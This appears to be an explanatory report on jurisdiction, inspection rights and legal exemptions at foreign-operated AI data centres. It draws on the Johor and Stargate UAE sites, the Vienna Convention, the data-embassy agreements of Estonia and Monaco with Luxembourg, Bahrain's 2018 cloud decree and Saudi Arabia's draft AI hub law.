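# Access, inspection and legal exemptions at foreign-operated AI data centres

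## What is a foreign-operated AI compute site, and who has power over it?

A foreign-operated AI data centre is located in one country (the host state) and run by a company or government of another (the home state). Companies build abroad partly for electricity, since getting it to new AI campuses in the United States can take years, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Host states want the investment. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of all the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, as Mustaffa reported in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The arrangement doesn't settle who may enter such a site or whose law applies to them inside.

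A large AI data centre is a group of warehouse-like halls containing racks of accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations. Fast cables join the chips so that thousands can work on one job. Transformers, backup generators and cooling equipment stand beside the halls, and fibre-optic lines connect the site to users who may be on another continent. The job the machines are doing at a given time is called the workload, and it is usually either training an AI model or answering requests to a finished one.

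Stargate UAE, under construction in Abu Dhabi, gives an idea of the scale. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) projects that by early 2028 the site will have computing power equivalent to about two million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, with 1,000 megawatts of power for the computers alone and a capital cost of $37.9 billion. The National estimates that at full load it would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres use today. In late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that none of the site's capacity was running yet and expected the first 200 megawatts in December, though the newest satellite image behind that forecast was a year old.

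### The parties and their roles

Up to nine parties can have power over such a site. They include the landowner, the building owner, and the operator, which runs the data centre day to day. A chip supplier sells the accelerators, a cloud customer rents computing time on them, and a model developer uses that time to build or run an AI model. The customer and the developer are often, but not always, the same company. The other three parties are the governments of the host state, the home state, and the supplier state, whose export rules govern the chips.

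At a site in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, different companies reportedly fill these roles. The Malaysian group YTL provides the building. Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, reportedly ran Nvidia chips there for Alibaba, the Chinese internet group. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* sets out these links, drawing on The New York Times and company filings. Megaspeed bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips in a few years, and three people familiar with the relationship told Mozur and Satariano, in *How Nvidia chips came within reach of Chinese military despite restrictions*, that Alibaba was its customer and backer.

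| Role | YTL site, Johor | Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
| Building owner or developer | YTL | Khazna, part of the Emirati company G42 |
| Operator | Speedmatrix (computers, as reported); YTL (power and cooling) | OpenAI and Oracle, as announced |
| Chip owner | Speedmatrix | G42 (likely) |
| Chip supplier | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Cloud customer | Alibaba (reported) | OpenAI |
| Model developer | Not established | OpenAI |
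| Host state | Malaysia | United Arab Emirates |
| Home state | Singapore, through Megaspeed | United States |
| Supplier state | United States | United States |

The Abu Dhabi column draws on EnterpriseAM for the division of work between builder and operators, Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) for Khazna's part, and Epoch AI for the likely owner and user of the chips.

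Some entries in the Johor column have stronger evidence than others. According to Malaysiakini's *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China*, YTL called reports that its data centres had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue" and said that it sells only space, power, cooling and connectivity. This business, called co-location, splits the operator's job between one company that keeps the building running and another that runs the computers in it. The evidence that Alibaba is a customer comes from unnamed sources and from an intelligence firm, which found that systems connected to YTL's network carried Alibaba's name. The evidence that Alibaba is a financier is stronger. Corporate records show that Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment to Apex, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed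 financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). Apex is therefore a tenth party, with a claim on those machines if Speedmatrix fails to meet certain obligations.

Private parties, including the landowner, can have power over a site. When another company linked to Megaspeed fell behind on payments for 52.54 acres in Johor, the seller's solicitors gave it 14 days to pay or risk losing the contract, and the company paid.

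At the YTL site the Chinese company is at most a customer and creditor. Alibaba's cloud division also runs its own Malaysian data centres, in Kuala Lumpur and Johor, and announced its sixth in November 2026, as Lowyat.NET's *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips* notes. The home state at those sites is China, so Malaysia deals with Beijing rather than Washington. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has preferred to rent. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* describes a plan for Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to provide it with about 36,000 Nvidia chips. Aolani says that its customers neither own the chips nor have claims over them. China therefore has power over ByteDance as the tenant, but none that comes from owning the chips.

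### Two grounds of jurisdiction

A state that claims authority over one of these sites usually relies on one of two principles. The territorial principle lets it regulate conduct that takes place on its soil or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle lets it regulate its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, take both principles from the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a lawyers' summary of the rules. They call the operator's nationality a "jurisdictional hook", meaning a way for a government to exercise authority over a data centre outside its borders.

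An operator can be bound by the laws of its home state and the host state at the same time. In a hypothetical case, the Chinese authorities order Alibaba's cloud division to hand over a customer's files from a server in Johor, while a Malaysian court has ordered it not to release them to anyone. Each order may be valid in the state that issued it, but the company cannot obey both. Such a conflict could arise because the United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to meet government data requests wherever the data are stored.

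The outcome depends less on which government has the better claim in theory than on which people and equipment each can reach. Malaysian police can enter the data hall in Johor, while Chinese police would need Malaysia's consent. But Chinese police can summon the parent company's directors at home, and head office may be able to copy a file or shut down a cluster remotely. Richardson and colleagues write that, in general, a government can turn a claim of jurisdiction into control only through enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states.

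Subsidiaries make jurisdiction by nationality less clear. Speedmatrix is registered in Malaysia, so Singapore's claim by nationality depends on its parent company, Megaspeed. Singapore's police inquiry is based on territory, because it concerns servers that passed through Singapore and the declarations companies made there about the servers' destination.

The supplier state also has power over the site through export controls on the chips. A US rule of November 2026 applies according to where the customer's parent company has its headquarters, and it can cover chips already installed abroad, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Malaysia's trade ministry says that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but expects companies in Malaysia to take them into account, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed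 subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. This position avoids a direct conflict between the two governments but leaves the operator to work out how to satisfy both.

### How much computing has a foreign operator

Richardson and colleagues also tried to measure how often the host country differs from the operator's home country. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, a standard question about whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", and searched by hand when the answer was unclear. They recorded 26 variables for each project, used a script to extract more from the source pages, and reviewed the results manually. When they stopped in the third quarter of 2024, they had found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of investment. None of the projects were in the United States. They counted a company as an operator if it either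 ran the data centre or provided cloud services.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| of which outside China | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| Domestic companies (other than Chinese) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

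US companies run fewer than one project in five, but those projects are expensive. Richardson and colleagues start from one industry estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States, then apply the 48% figure to the remaining 46%. They suggest that US jurisdiction could extend to about 76% of world capacity (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48).

These numbers are rough, and the paper calls them initial estimates. The largest gap in the data is the 36% of investment with no known operator. US companies' share could be anywhere from 48% to 84%, depending on how much of that investment they run. Among projects with a known operator, they run about 75% by value. The paper also says that foreign companies operate about 53% of the total, but this appears to include Chinese companies inside China. Without them, the share is roughly 49%.

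Investment is also an imperfect measure of computing capacity. Large buyers get discounts on hardware, and labour and shipping cost more in some countries than in others. An ordinary cloud centre and an AI site that cost the same may hold very different numbers of accelerators. The search question may also have biased the sample, since it asked specifically about partnerships with large companies, and data on Chinese projects were scarce. Richardson and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026, but the data predate Stargate UAE. The study supports the modest claim that foreign companies, most often American ones, operate a large part of the computing that governments think of as theirs.

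### Access, inspection and exemption

Access is permission to enter a site or to see its records or systems. Inspection is access used to check whether the site follows a stated rule. An exemption releases the site from a rule of the host country's law.

A host state can grant access, inspection rights and legal exemptions separately. An engineer who comes in to repair a cooling pump has access but inspects nothing. A host that waives import duty on servers grants an exemption, but its customs officers may still open the crates, and outsiders gain no right to inspect. A data embassy involves a much larger exemption, because it is data centre space abroad whose contents stay under the law and control of the state that placed them there.

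Megaspeed is an example of inspection without exemption. In December 2025 it said that the US export-control agency, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had all carried out on-site inspections or reviews in the previous six months, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. Nothing in the article suggests that Speedmatrix had any special status in Malaysian law. The ministry later said that its visits were routine monitoring and did not mean it had cleared the company, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*.

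What an inspection can reveal depends on whether the inspector examines the building, the hardware, the records or the workload. The building's grid connection and cooling plant roughly indicate the most computing the site can do. Inspectors can check whether the accelerators that entered the country are still there by counting them and comparing their serial numbers with customs papers. Records such as contracts, invoices and access logs show who rents the machines and who controls or backs the tenant. Only the workload shows what the machines are computing, but examining it is the most intrusive of the four checks because it can expose a customer's data or a developer's model.

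In Johor, Malaysian customs wanted to know whether chips had left the country, which can be checked using the hardware and shipping papers. The US rule concerns whom a data centre computes for, and that information is in the customer records. An inspector could therefore confirm that every chip was in its rack without learning who was using it. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users, so the claim that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market is an industry estimate.

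### What a host can ordinarily do

Where no treaty or special statute applies, a foreign company's data centre is treated much like a foreign company's factory. Planning authorities decide whether it can be built and on what terms. Fire, electrical and workplace inspectors can enter under ordinary safety law. Police can search the site and seize servers with whatever warrant local law requires. The tax office can audit the local company, and customs can hold shipments. The details vary by country, but foreign ownership alone does not exempt a site from any of these powers.

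Permits matter more than they seem to. Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious setbacks at 12% of the projects they studied, and political or regulatory trouble in the host country was among the most common causes. In the Netherlands the share was 25%, and environmental regulation was the recurring obstacle.

Malaysia used several of these powers in November 2026. Its trade ministry, which had already made verification visits, worked with customs to trace Speedmatrix's chips. Since July 2025 anyone moving high-performance US AI chips out of the country has needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, and false statements to customs about them are an offence under the Customs Act 1967. A blacklisted tenant can also lose its premises without any official entering them. After the United States blacklisted Speedmatrix and six other companies, Malaysia's investment agency began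 advising every data centre operator in the country not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that DayOne, a data centre company, then cut its ties with Speedmatrix.

Malaysia had full territorial jurisdiction and its officials could visit, but it had few rules to apply. Speedmatrix needed no exemption to import AI chips, because Malaysia did not require a permit from anyone. The Standard's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* quotes the trade minister as saying that if the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". No law governed who could rent the machines or required anyone to tell the government who did. The government is now drafting legislation that would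 make operators disclose their identities and locations, the identities of their largest cloud customers, their chip imports and their electricity use. Those disclosures would cover the building, the hardware and part of the records, but not the workload.

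## How can a treaty bar the host from entering a data centre?

Malaysian officials could visit the data hall in Johor because no treaty barred them. A host state can give up that power by promising in a treaty that its officials will not enter a particular site, search it or seize anything in it unless the home state agrees. Lawyers call this protection inviolability. Embassies have had it for centuries, and Estonia and Monaco have obtained it for data centres in Luxembourg. Their agreements are useful models for a foreign AI site that the host may not enter.

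### What the Vienna Convention protects

The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations sets out the modern rules for embassies, which it calls "missions" (Centre for International Law, *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, 1961). Article 22 bars the host's officials from entering a mission's premises without the consent of its head. The premises and the property in them are also immune from search, from requisition (taking for public use) and from attachment and execution (seizure by court order). Article 24 protects the mission's archives and documents "at any time and wherever they may be". Article 27 lets the mission communicate freely with its government, including in code, and forbids the host to open the diplomatic bag, the marked packages in which the mission sends documents and official equipment.

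Article 22 contains no exception for emergencies or abuse. Denza's *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, a 2009 introduction for the United Nations, explains that the host needs consent to enter even in these cases.

An embassy is still on the host's territory, and its staff must still obey the host's law, but the host may not go in to enforce it.

A home state would struggle to protect a data centre by declaring it part of its embassy. The convention covers buildings "irrespective of ownership", but only if they are used for the purposes of the mission. Article 3 lists a mission's functions, which include representing its state, protecting its nationals, negotiating, reporting home and promoting friendly relations. A server that stores the ambassador's files serves those purposes, but a hall used to train AI models or rent out computing time does not. Because the list is open-ended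 and includes developing economic relations, a home state might argue that an AI campus belongs on it, but running a business is different from promoting trade. Article 41, in the English wording printed by the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1973), East Germany's law gazette, also forbids any use of the premises that is incompatible with the mission's functions.

The host can also stop an embassy from growing into a data centre by insisting that the mission stay a "reasonable and normal" size, or by refusing the express consent the mission needs to open offices in another town.

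The negotiators of 1961 argued about a similar problem, radio transmitters in embassies. Only technologically advanced states had them, and other states worried that embassies would broadcast propaganda from rooms the host could not enter. Against the wishes of all the major states, a committee of the whole conference voted to require the host's consent and "proper arrangements" for using the transmitter under the host's law. The final text kept the consent requirement but dropped the arrangements, which, as Denza notes, might have implied a right of inspection. A host can therefore refuse a transmitter, but once it has agreed to one, it cannot enter the embassy to check how the transmitter is used.

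The diplomatic bag had a similar history. Under the older custom, a host could challenge the courier if it suspected a bag. The sending state could then take the bag back unopened or let officials of both states supervise an inspection. The 1961 convention abolished this procedure for embassies, but Article 35 of the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations (1963) kept a version of it for consulates. A data-centre treaty could use the same procedure for a suspect crate of servers, which the home state would either open in front of both sides or take back.

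### Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg

In 2007 cyberattacks took down 58 Estonian websites, including those of the government and several banks. The attacks encouraged Estonia to keep copies of its data and services abroad, according to *E-embassies in Luxembourg*, a page on the Luxembourg government's promotional website, luxembourg.public.lu. Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement on 20 June 2017. Its full text is in the bill to approve it, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg …“* (2017). The agreement's preamble describes it as in the spirit of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, but adds that the convention is "not sufficient" as a legal framework for hosting data.

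**Articles 1 and 2** define the site. Luxembourg provides a dedicated space in working order inside a data centre, and Estonia pays rent for it. The protected equipment must be owned by Estonia, used to store its data and agreed on by both states' technical authorities, so Luxembourg has a say over the equipment before it loses the right to inspect it.

Article 3 makes the premises inviolable. No Luxembourg official, whether administrative, judicial, military or police, may enter without the prior approval of Estonia's authorised representative. Luxembourg may presume that approval in a fire or other emergency that needs immediate protective measures and could endanger safety.

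**Article 4** obliges Luxembourg to protect the premises against intrusion and damage as well as it protects its own.

Article 5 gives Estonia's equipment and software licences immunity "from every form of legal process", so a creditor of Estonia could not ask a Luxembourg court to seize the servers.

Under **Article 6**, all the data and information systems that Estonia stores on the premises count as Estonian state archives, which are inviolable. Estonia may use any code or encryption in its official communications. Luxembourg may not censor or restrict any communication of the premises.

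**Article 7** bars Estonia from using the premises in any way that conflicts with the purpose of the agreement or with other rules of international law.

Under Article 8, three arbitrators decide any dispute that the two states cannot settle, and their decision is final. The article also keeps Luxembourg's law in place as a supplement to international and European law. In its report on the bill, the parliamentary committee gave the example of Luxembourg's tax rules, which can apply to the centre without being mentioned in the agreement (Chambre des Députés, *Dossier consolidé Projet de loi 7185*, 2023).

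Article 10 lets either side end the agreement without giving a reason, with 24 months' notice. When the agreement ends, Luxembourg must hand the equipment and archives to Estonia's representative. If it cannot identify a representative, it must protect the equipment and archives as it would its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia appears.

The Luxembourg government's explanatory note to the bill states that the centre is not legally or diplomatically an embassy, that the Vienna Convention does not apply to the agreement, and that individuals receive no privileges or immunities. An Estonian technician who commits a crime in the server room can therefore be arrested after leaving the centre.

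Nothing in the agreement makes data embassies the "sovereign territory" of the country that owns the data, although the promotional page claims that they are. Monaco's government evidently did not regard its data centre in Luxembourg as part of Monaco either. In 2023 it proposed a law to let Monaco's courts try people who hack the centre, and the Conseil National's *Projet de loi portant modification des articles 7 et 8 du Code de procédure pénale* (2023) describes the centre as outside the principality's territory. The law would give the courts power over offences that foreigners commit abroad, which would be unnecessary if the centre were in Monaco's territory.

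### When the host may enter in an emergency

The emergency rule in Article 3 resembles the rule for consulates more than the one for embassies. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations lets the host assume the consent of the head of the consulate in a fire or other disaster that requires prompt protective action. Article 31 also protects a smaller area than the embassy rule does, because it bars entry only to the part of the building used exclusively for the consulate's work.

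Data centres need a rule for emergencies more than most offices do, because they have large electrical systems and batteries, and a fire in one tenant's room can spread to the next. Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg covers fire and "other emergencies" that could endanger safety, and does not require the danger to be physical. If someone used the servers to attack a hospital's computers, Luxembourg could argue that this was an emergency and that its officials could enter to disconnect the servers. Estonia could answer that the clause covers only physical dangers, because its only example is fire. No tribunal has decided the point. Even if Luxembourg won, the archives would stay inviolable, so its officials could disconnect a machine but would have no right to read its contents.

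### How Monaco's agreement differs

Monaco signed its own agreement with Luxembourg on 15 July 2021. It wanted a backup site at least 150 kilometres away and covers only about two square kilometres, so the site had to be abroad. Luxembourg's Conseil d'État (2022), which advises on draft laws, found the text similar to Estonia's but much more detailed. The explanatory note repeats that the centre is not an embassy and that individuals receive no immunity.

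The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de l’Accord entre le Grand-Duché de Luxembourg …* (2022) limits entry to Monaco's official representatives, authorised agents and judicial authorities. Monaco's judges can therefore send someone into a building in Luxembourg that Luxembourg's judges cannot search. The limit also applies to officials of other countries, so a similar clause at an AI site would shut out export-control officers from the state that supplied the chips unless the home state let them in.

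Luxembourg must also give Monaco six months' notice before it sells the premises or changes their manager, except in urgent cases. The emergency rule is narrower than Estonia's because it presumes consent only when someone must enter to protect the premises themselves. That wording would be hard to apply to a cyberattack on a hospital elsewhere.

| Site | Entry in a fire | Protection of equipment | Immunity for staff |
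|---|---|---|---|
| Embassy | Only with consent | No search, requisition or court-ordered seizure | Broad for diplomats |
| Consulate | Host may assume consent | No requisition; expropriation possible with compensation | For official acts |
| Estonia's data centre | Host may presume approval | Immune from every form of legal process | None |
| Monaco's data centre | Host may presume approval, to protect the premises | Immune from court-ordered seizure | None |

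### A limit on use that the host cannot check

Article 7 of the Estonian agreement forbids improper use, but Article 3 lets the home state keep out the host officials who might discover it. If a host heard that the home state had begun renting its protected servers to a private AI company, the host could ask to visit, but the home state could refuse without breaking the agreement.

The host can then go to arbitration. Each side has two months to appoint an arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If the tribunal is still incomplete after three months, either side may ask the President of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) to make the missing appointments. The tribunal adopts its own rules of procedure, but the agreement gives it no express power to order a visit or to act urgently while the case is pending. The host would have to prove its suspicion with evidence from outside the room,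 such as a customer's invoice or a former employee's testimony.

General treaty law also lets a state suspend or end a treaty after a serious breach by the other side, but the host must again show that a breach took place. The host can give notice under Article 10 without proof, but it must then wait two years, during which the room stays closed. At the end, it must hand over the equipment and archives without examining them, so it might never find out whether there was a breach.

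This risk was small in Luxembourg. According to the minutes of the parliamentary committee's meeting of 13 October 2017, the centre would have no internet connection, which makes it poorly suited to commerce or attacks. Luxembourg also maintains the data centre around the Estonian room. The two governments trust each other, and the agreement relies on that trust instead of inspection.

### London and Tehran

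The host state may not enter an embassy without consent, even when someone inside breaks its trust. On 17 April 1984 someone inside the Libyan mission in London fired on a demonstration and killed Yvonne Fletcher, a police officer. Police surrounded the building but did not go in. Britain broke off diplomatic relations, and, as Denza recounts, everyone in the mission left England protected by immunity. British police searched the building only after they had gone. The killing led to calls to weaken the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, but states left its rules almost unchanged.

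Britain's remedy was unsatisfying, but the Libyans were out of the country ten days after the shooting. A host with an agreement like Estonia's would have to wait 24 months for the same result. Britain could also easily show that an abuse had taken place, because the gunfire came from the building in front of witnesses, whereas misuse of a data centre may leave no sign visible from outside.

In Tehran, by contrast, the host government accepted the seizure of the United States embassy by militants in November 1979, and Americans remained hostages for more than a year. The United States sued Iran at the ICJ. Iran did not argue a proper defence, but it wrote to the court about decades of American interference in the country. In May 1980 the court held that this interference, even if proved, could not justify Iran's actions. It called diplomatic law a "self-contained régime" that already gave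 the host its remedies against abuse: expelling diplomats, or breaking off relations and closing the mission.

The judgment does not directly bind the host of a data embassy, because it interprets conventions that do not apply there. Its reasoning would still help a home state whose server room the host had raided. The home state would argue that the two governments had chosen arbitration and termination as their remedies. The host could reply that expulsion takes days and termination takes two years, so its remedies are much weaker than those the court considered. That seems a better reason to write a faster remedy into the treaty than to enter by force.

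Tehran also shows that inviolability cannot physically stop a government that decides to ignore it. Denza credits the convention's success partly to the long stability of its basic rules and partly to reciprocity, because every state has embassies abroad and its own diplomats may suffer if it mistreats those of other states. Foreign AI sites offer much less reciprocity. Gulf and Southeast Asian countries have embassies in the United States, but they don't run AI campuses of comparable size there. In this respect the situation looks more like the dispute over radio transmitters, where a few advanced states wanted a protection that the others had little use for.

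### Applying the model to an AI site

The agreements with Estonia and Monaco each cover a room. LuxConnect's DC1.3 data centre has 5,500 square metres of IT space in total, and Stargate UAE is planned to be far larger, at 1,000 megawatts. A host gives up little by closing a few racks to its safety, labour and environmental inspectors, but it would give up a large part of its ordinary regulation by closing a campus with its own transformers, backup generators and hundreds of contractors. The consular rule suggests a compromise in which the treaty would protect only the halls that the home state uses exclusively for the agreed purpose, so inspectors could still visit the generator yard and the cooling plant.

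The notice period is also a bigger drawback for the host when the data centre is large. At the pace that Epoch AI projects for Stargate UAE, if a host gave 24 months' notice when the first hall opened, the operator could finish the campus before the notice ran out.

The greater difficulty is that a company would run the site. Luxembourg's protection attaches to equipment that Estonia owns and data that Estonia stores. At Stargate UAE the likely owner of the chips is G42, an Emirati company, so the same wording would not cover them even if the United States were the other party to the treaty. The committee minutes of October 2017, in the Chambre des Députés file, record that private companies cannot have the privilege. (They print "privilège d'unité", apparently a slip for "immunité".)

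Monaco's agreement is more flexible about who it covers, because it defines "Monaco" to include any entity that the principality designates. A home state might try to designate its AI company in the same way. But the preamble limits the agreement's purpose to data that Monaco holds in exercising its powers as a sovereign state, and a chatbot for paying subscribers is hard to fit within that purpose.

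#### Are model weights archives?

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. They are the most valuable thing in the building, and a home state would want them protected. Article 6 of the Estonian agreement would protect weights that the state itself stored in the premises, because everything it stores there counts as its archives, whatever the content. The article would not cover weights that belong to a company and serve its own business.

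The diplomatic convention gives less help. Article 24 protects the archives "of the mission" but does not define archives. It could be argued that model weights qualify because they are a stored file like any other and a state may have good reasons to keep them secret. The main objection is that states protect archives to keep a confidential record of their business, whereas weights are there to be run. Protecting the file would not necessarily protect what the model does for its users.

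Data embassies also do more than store records, so the contrast is not complete. Monaco's site is meant to keep public services running if the computers at home fail. But this is still government work, which is the basis of both agreements. A treaty for an AI site could make the model's weights inviolable while requiring the operator to show the host records of who used the model and for what.

#### Does immunity survive commercial use?

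Even without a data-embassy treaty, a home state has immunity from the host's courts under general international law. That immunity is weakest in commercial dealings. Courts in many countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, refuse it when a state makes the kind of deal that any company could make. Under the United Nations Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property (2004), a state likewise generally cannot plead immunity in a dispute over a commercial transaction with a foreign company, and a creditor who wins may, under certain conditions, seize property that the state uses commercially. If a home state rented out its own accelerators by the hour and did not pay its cooling contractor, the contractor could sue and might eventually take the accelerators.

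A private operator has even less protection. It has no state immunity for selling computing services, so its customers, suppliers and employees can sue it in the host's courts.

A treaty can change these results. Article 5 of the Estonian agreement has no exception for commercial property, so on its wording the contractor could not have protected machines seized. Renting out the machines would probably break Article 7, but the agreement does not provide that a breach ends immunity, and embassies remain inviolable even when they are misused. The contractor would remain unpaid while the two governments argued about whether the home state was allowed to do business there. A host that wants paying customers on a protected site can prevent this by writing a commercial exception into the treaty. Its officials would still have to stay out of the halls, but its courts would keep authority over contracts,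 debts and rental income.

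## Can a host grant the same exemptions by its own law?

A host can also exempt foreign data centres without a treaty, by changing its own law. It passes one statute, and its government then names the foreign states, companies or sites that benefit. Bahrain has had such a law since 2018, and Saudi Arabia published a draft in April 2025. Both offer private companies an exemption that only the state receives under Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg. But Bahrain's law exempts only the customers' data and software, so its officials can still enter the building. The Saudi draft could also keep officials out of a building, but only for a country that also signed a treaty.

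### What Bahrain's decree exempts

Bahrain's *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission, 2018, English translation) concerns "customer content", which is roughly whatever a foreign customer puts on a cloud provider's machines in Bahrain or produces with them. Under section 3, this content is subject to the laws of the customer's own country, whose courts and authorities have exclusive jurisdiction over it. Those courts and authorities can order the provider or the customer to disclose the content, give access to it or preserve it.

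The applicable law therefore depends on the customer's home country, regardless of who operates the site. If an Italian company rents computing time from an American cloud provider in Bahrain, Italian law covers its files, while Cypriot law covers a Cypriot company's files on the next rack. The rule is less clear for a company with ties to several countries, because it refers to the state where the customer is "domiciled, constituted or established". A company registered in Bermuda and managed from Italy might come under either country's law, and the decree has no rule for choosing between them.

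Customer content includes software, data, text, sound, pictures and "any computational results" that the customer or its users derive from the service. When a company trains an AI model on rented accelerators, the finished weights are most naturally read as a computational result, and so are the answers the model later gives. Bahrain's decree would therefore cover a private company's weights, whereas Estonia's agreement covers only what the state stores. The definition does not mention a provider's records about its customers, such as contracts, invoices and electricity use. Bahrain can probably still demand those, so it could find out who was renting accelerators and how many, but not what they were computing.

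The decree applies only to companies that provide cloud services to the public. A developer that built a centre in Bahrain purely to train its own models would have no customers as the decree defines them, so Bahraini law would apply in full to its data. The developer could probably avoid this by renting from a public cloud company instead.

Suppose an Italian prosecutor orders a provider in Bahrain to disclose an Italian customer's files. The provider must notify Bahrain's Attorney General in writing as soon as practicable and send him a copy of the order, but the decree does not let him veto it. If the provider does not comply, the prosecutor can ask Bahrain for help. The Attorney General or a judge must then enforce the order, provided that it is final and cannot be appealed. This condition makes the decree weak in urgent cases, because an order to stop a company from deleting its logs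 may still be open to appeal when the logs are deleted.

The decree does not mention the building, the equipment or the staff, so it does not make the site inviolable. Fire inspectors, customs officers and police keep whatever powers other Bahraini laws give them. If police lawfully seized a server that held a foreign customer's files, they could probably keep the machine but would need help from the customer's country to read the files, because that country has exclusive jurisdiction over access to the content. The decree makes no exception for a customer who uses the machines against Bahrain itself. Section 5 allows for treaties that give more protection, so a state that wanted an inviolable site could try to negotiate such a treaty.

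### The states on Bahrain's list

The exemption applies only if Bahrain's Council of Ministers has designated both the customer's country and the data centre in a regulation published in the official gazette. Amazon Web Services opened three data centres in Bahrain in July 2019. Fawcett, Jhala and Osman, writing afterwards for the law firm Al Tamimi & Company, noted that the council had not yet designated any countries or data centres.

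In January 2025, Bahrain granted Italy sovereignty over its subscribers' data in Bahraini cloud centres, according to the Information & eGovernment Authority's *Italian Republic Granted Sovereignty Over Data in Bahrain-based Cloud Computing Centers* (2025). Cyprus followed on 27 January 2026, as the authority reported in *Bahrain and Cyprus sign Data Sovereignty initiative to strengthen cooperation* (2026). The authority announced the same status for Bermuda six days later in *In line with the Visit of the Prime Minister of Bermuda* (2026). Data in Bahrain can also stay under Swiss law, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026). None of the authority's three announcements names a data centre, so they do not show whether Amazon's sites have the exemption.

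The council can also remove a state or a data centre from the list, and the decree does not require it to give a reason. The exemption then continues for 120 calendar days after the new regulation takes effect. The council cannot remove just one of a provider's centres, because designation and removal both apply to all of the provider's centres in the country.

A business that loses the exemption can keep running its accelerators, but from day 121 Bahraini law applies to any content its customers have left on the machines. By then, a customer who wanted to hide content would have had four months to copy it elsewhere and delete it.

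### Who investigates?

One objection to this kind of law is that it can leave no country enforcing public law at the data centre. A data centre and its customer can choose by contract which country's law governs their dealings, but they cannot contract out of public law, such as the rules on data protection and cybersecurity. If hackers steal files from the centre, some authority has to investigate. Yeong, in *Understanding Data Embassies and Corridors*, worries that the host will decline to act because it has set its own law aside, and that the customer's country will also do nothing. That country may not know that a company has chosen its law, may not have agreed to investigate, or may be unable to collect evidence from abroad.

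Bahrain's recent announcements answer part of this objection. Cyprus's foreign minister signed a memorandum of understanding, so Cyprus at least knows that its law applies. But a Cypriot investigator still needs Bahrain's permission to enter a hall there, and the decree provides for help only with final orders about content. If a Cypriot company used rented accelerators to run an online fraud, Bahraini police could enter the hall but might have no right to examine the workload, and Cyprus, which would have that right, would have no officers in the building.

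Yeong also doubts that such laws achieve their commercial purpose. Some countries require companies to keep certain data at home. Those rules bind the customer in its own country, so Bahrain cannot lift them by promising that the customer's law will apply in Bahrain.

### Saudi Arabia's three kinds of hub

Saudi Arabia's technology regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, consulted the public on a draft Global AI Hub Law from 14 April to 14 May 2025 (CST, 2025). The draft does not regulate AI, and the term appears only in its title, according to CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025). Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains that a "hub" is a whole data centre or a physically separate, clearly marked part of one. The draft describes three kinds of hub and uses the term "guest country"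 for a state that signs a treaty to set one up.

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Guest country | A company | A provider registered in Saudi Arabia |
| Who uses it | Guest country only | The company or its customers | The provider's customers |
| Law that applies to the data | Guest country's | Guest country's | That of the customer's country |
| What it needs | Treaty with Saudi Arabia | Treaty, and the operator's agreement with the Saudi authority | Saudi approval of the provider and of the foreign state |
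| Immunity for the premises | Yes, as the treaty defines it | Unclear | None listed |
| Exemption after termination | For the period in the treaty | For the period in the treaty | 120 days or longer |

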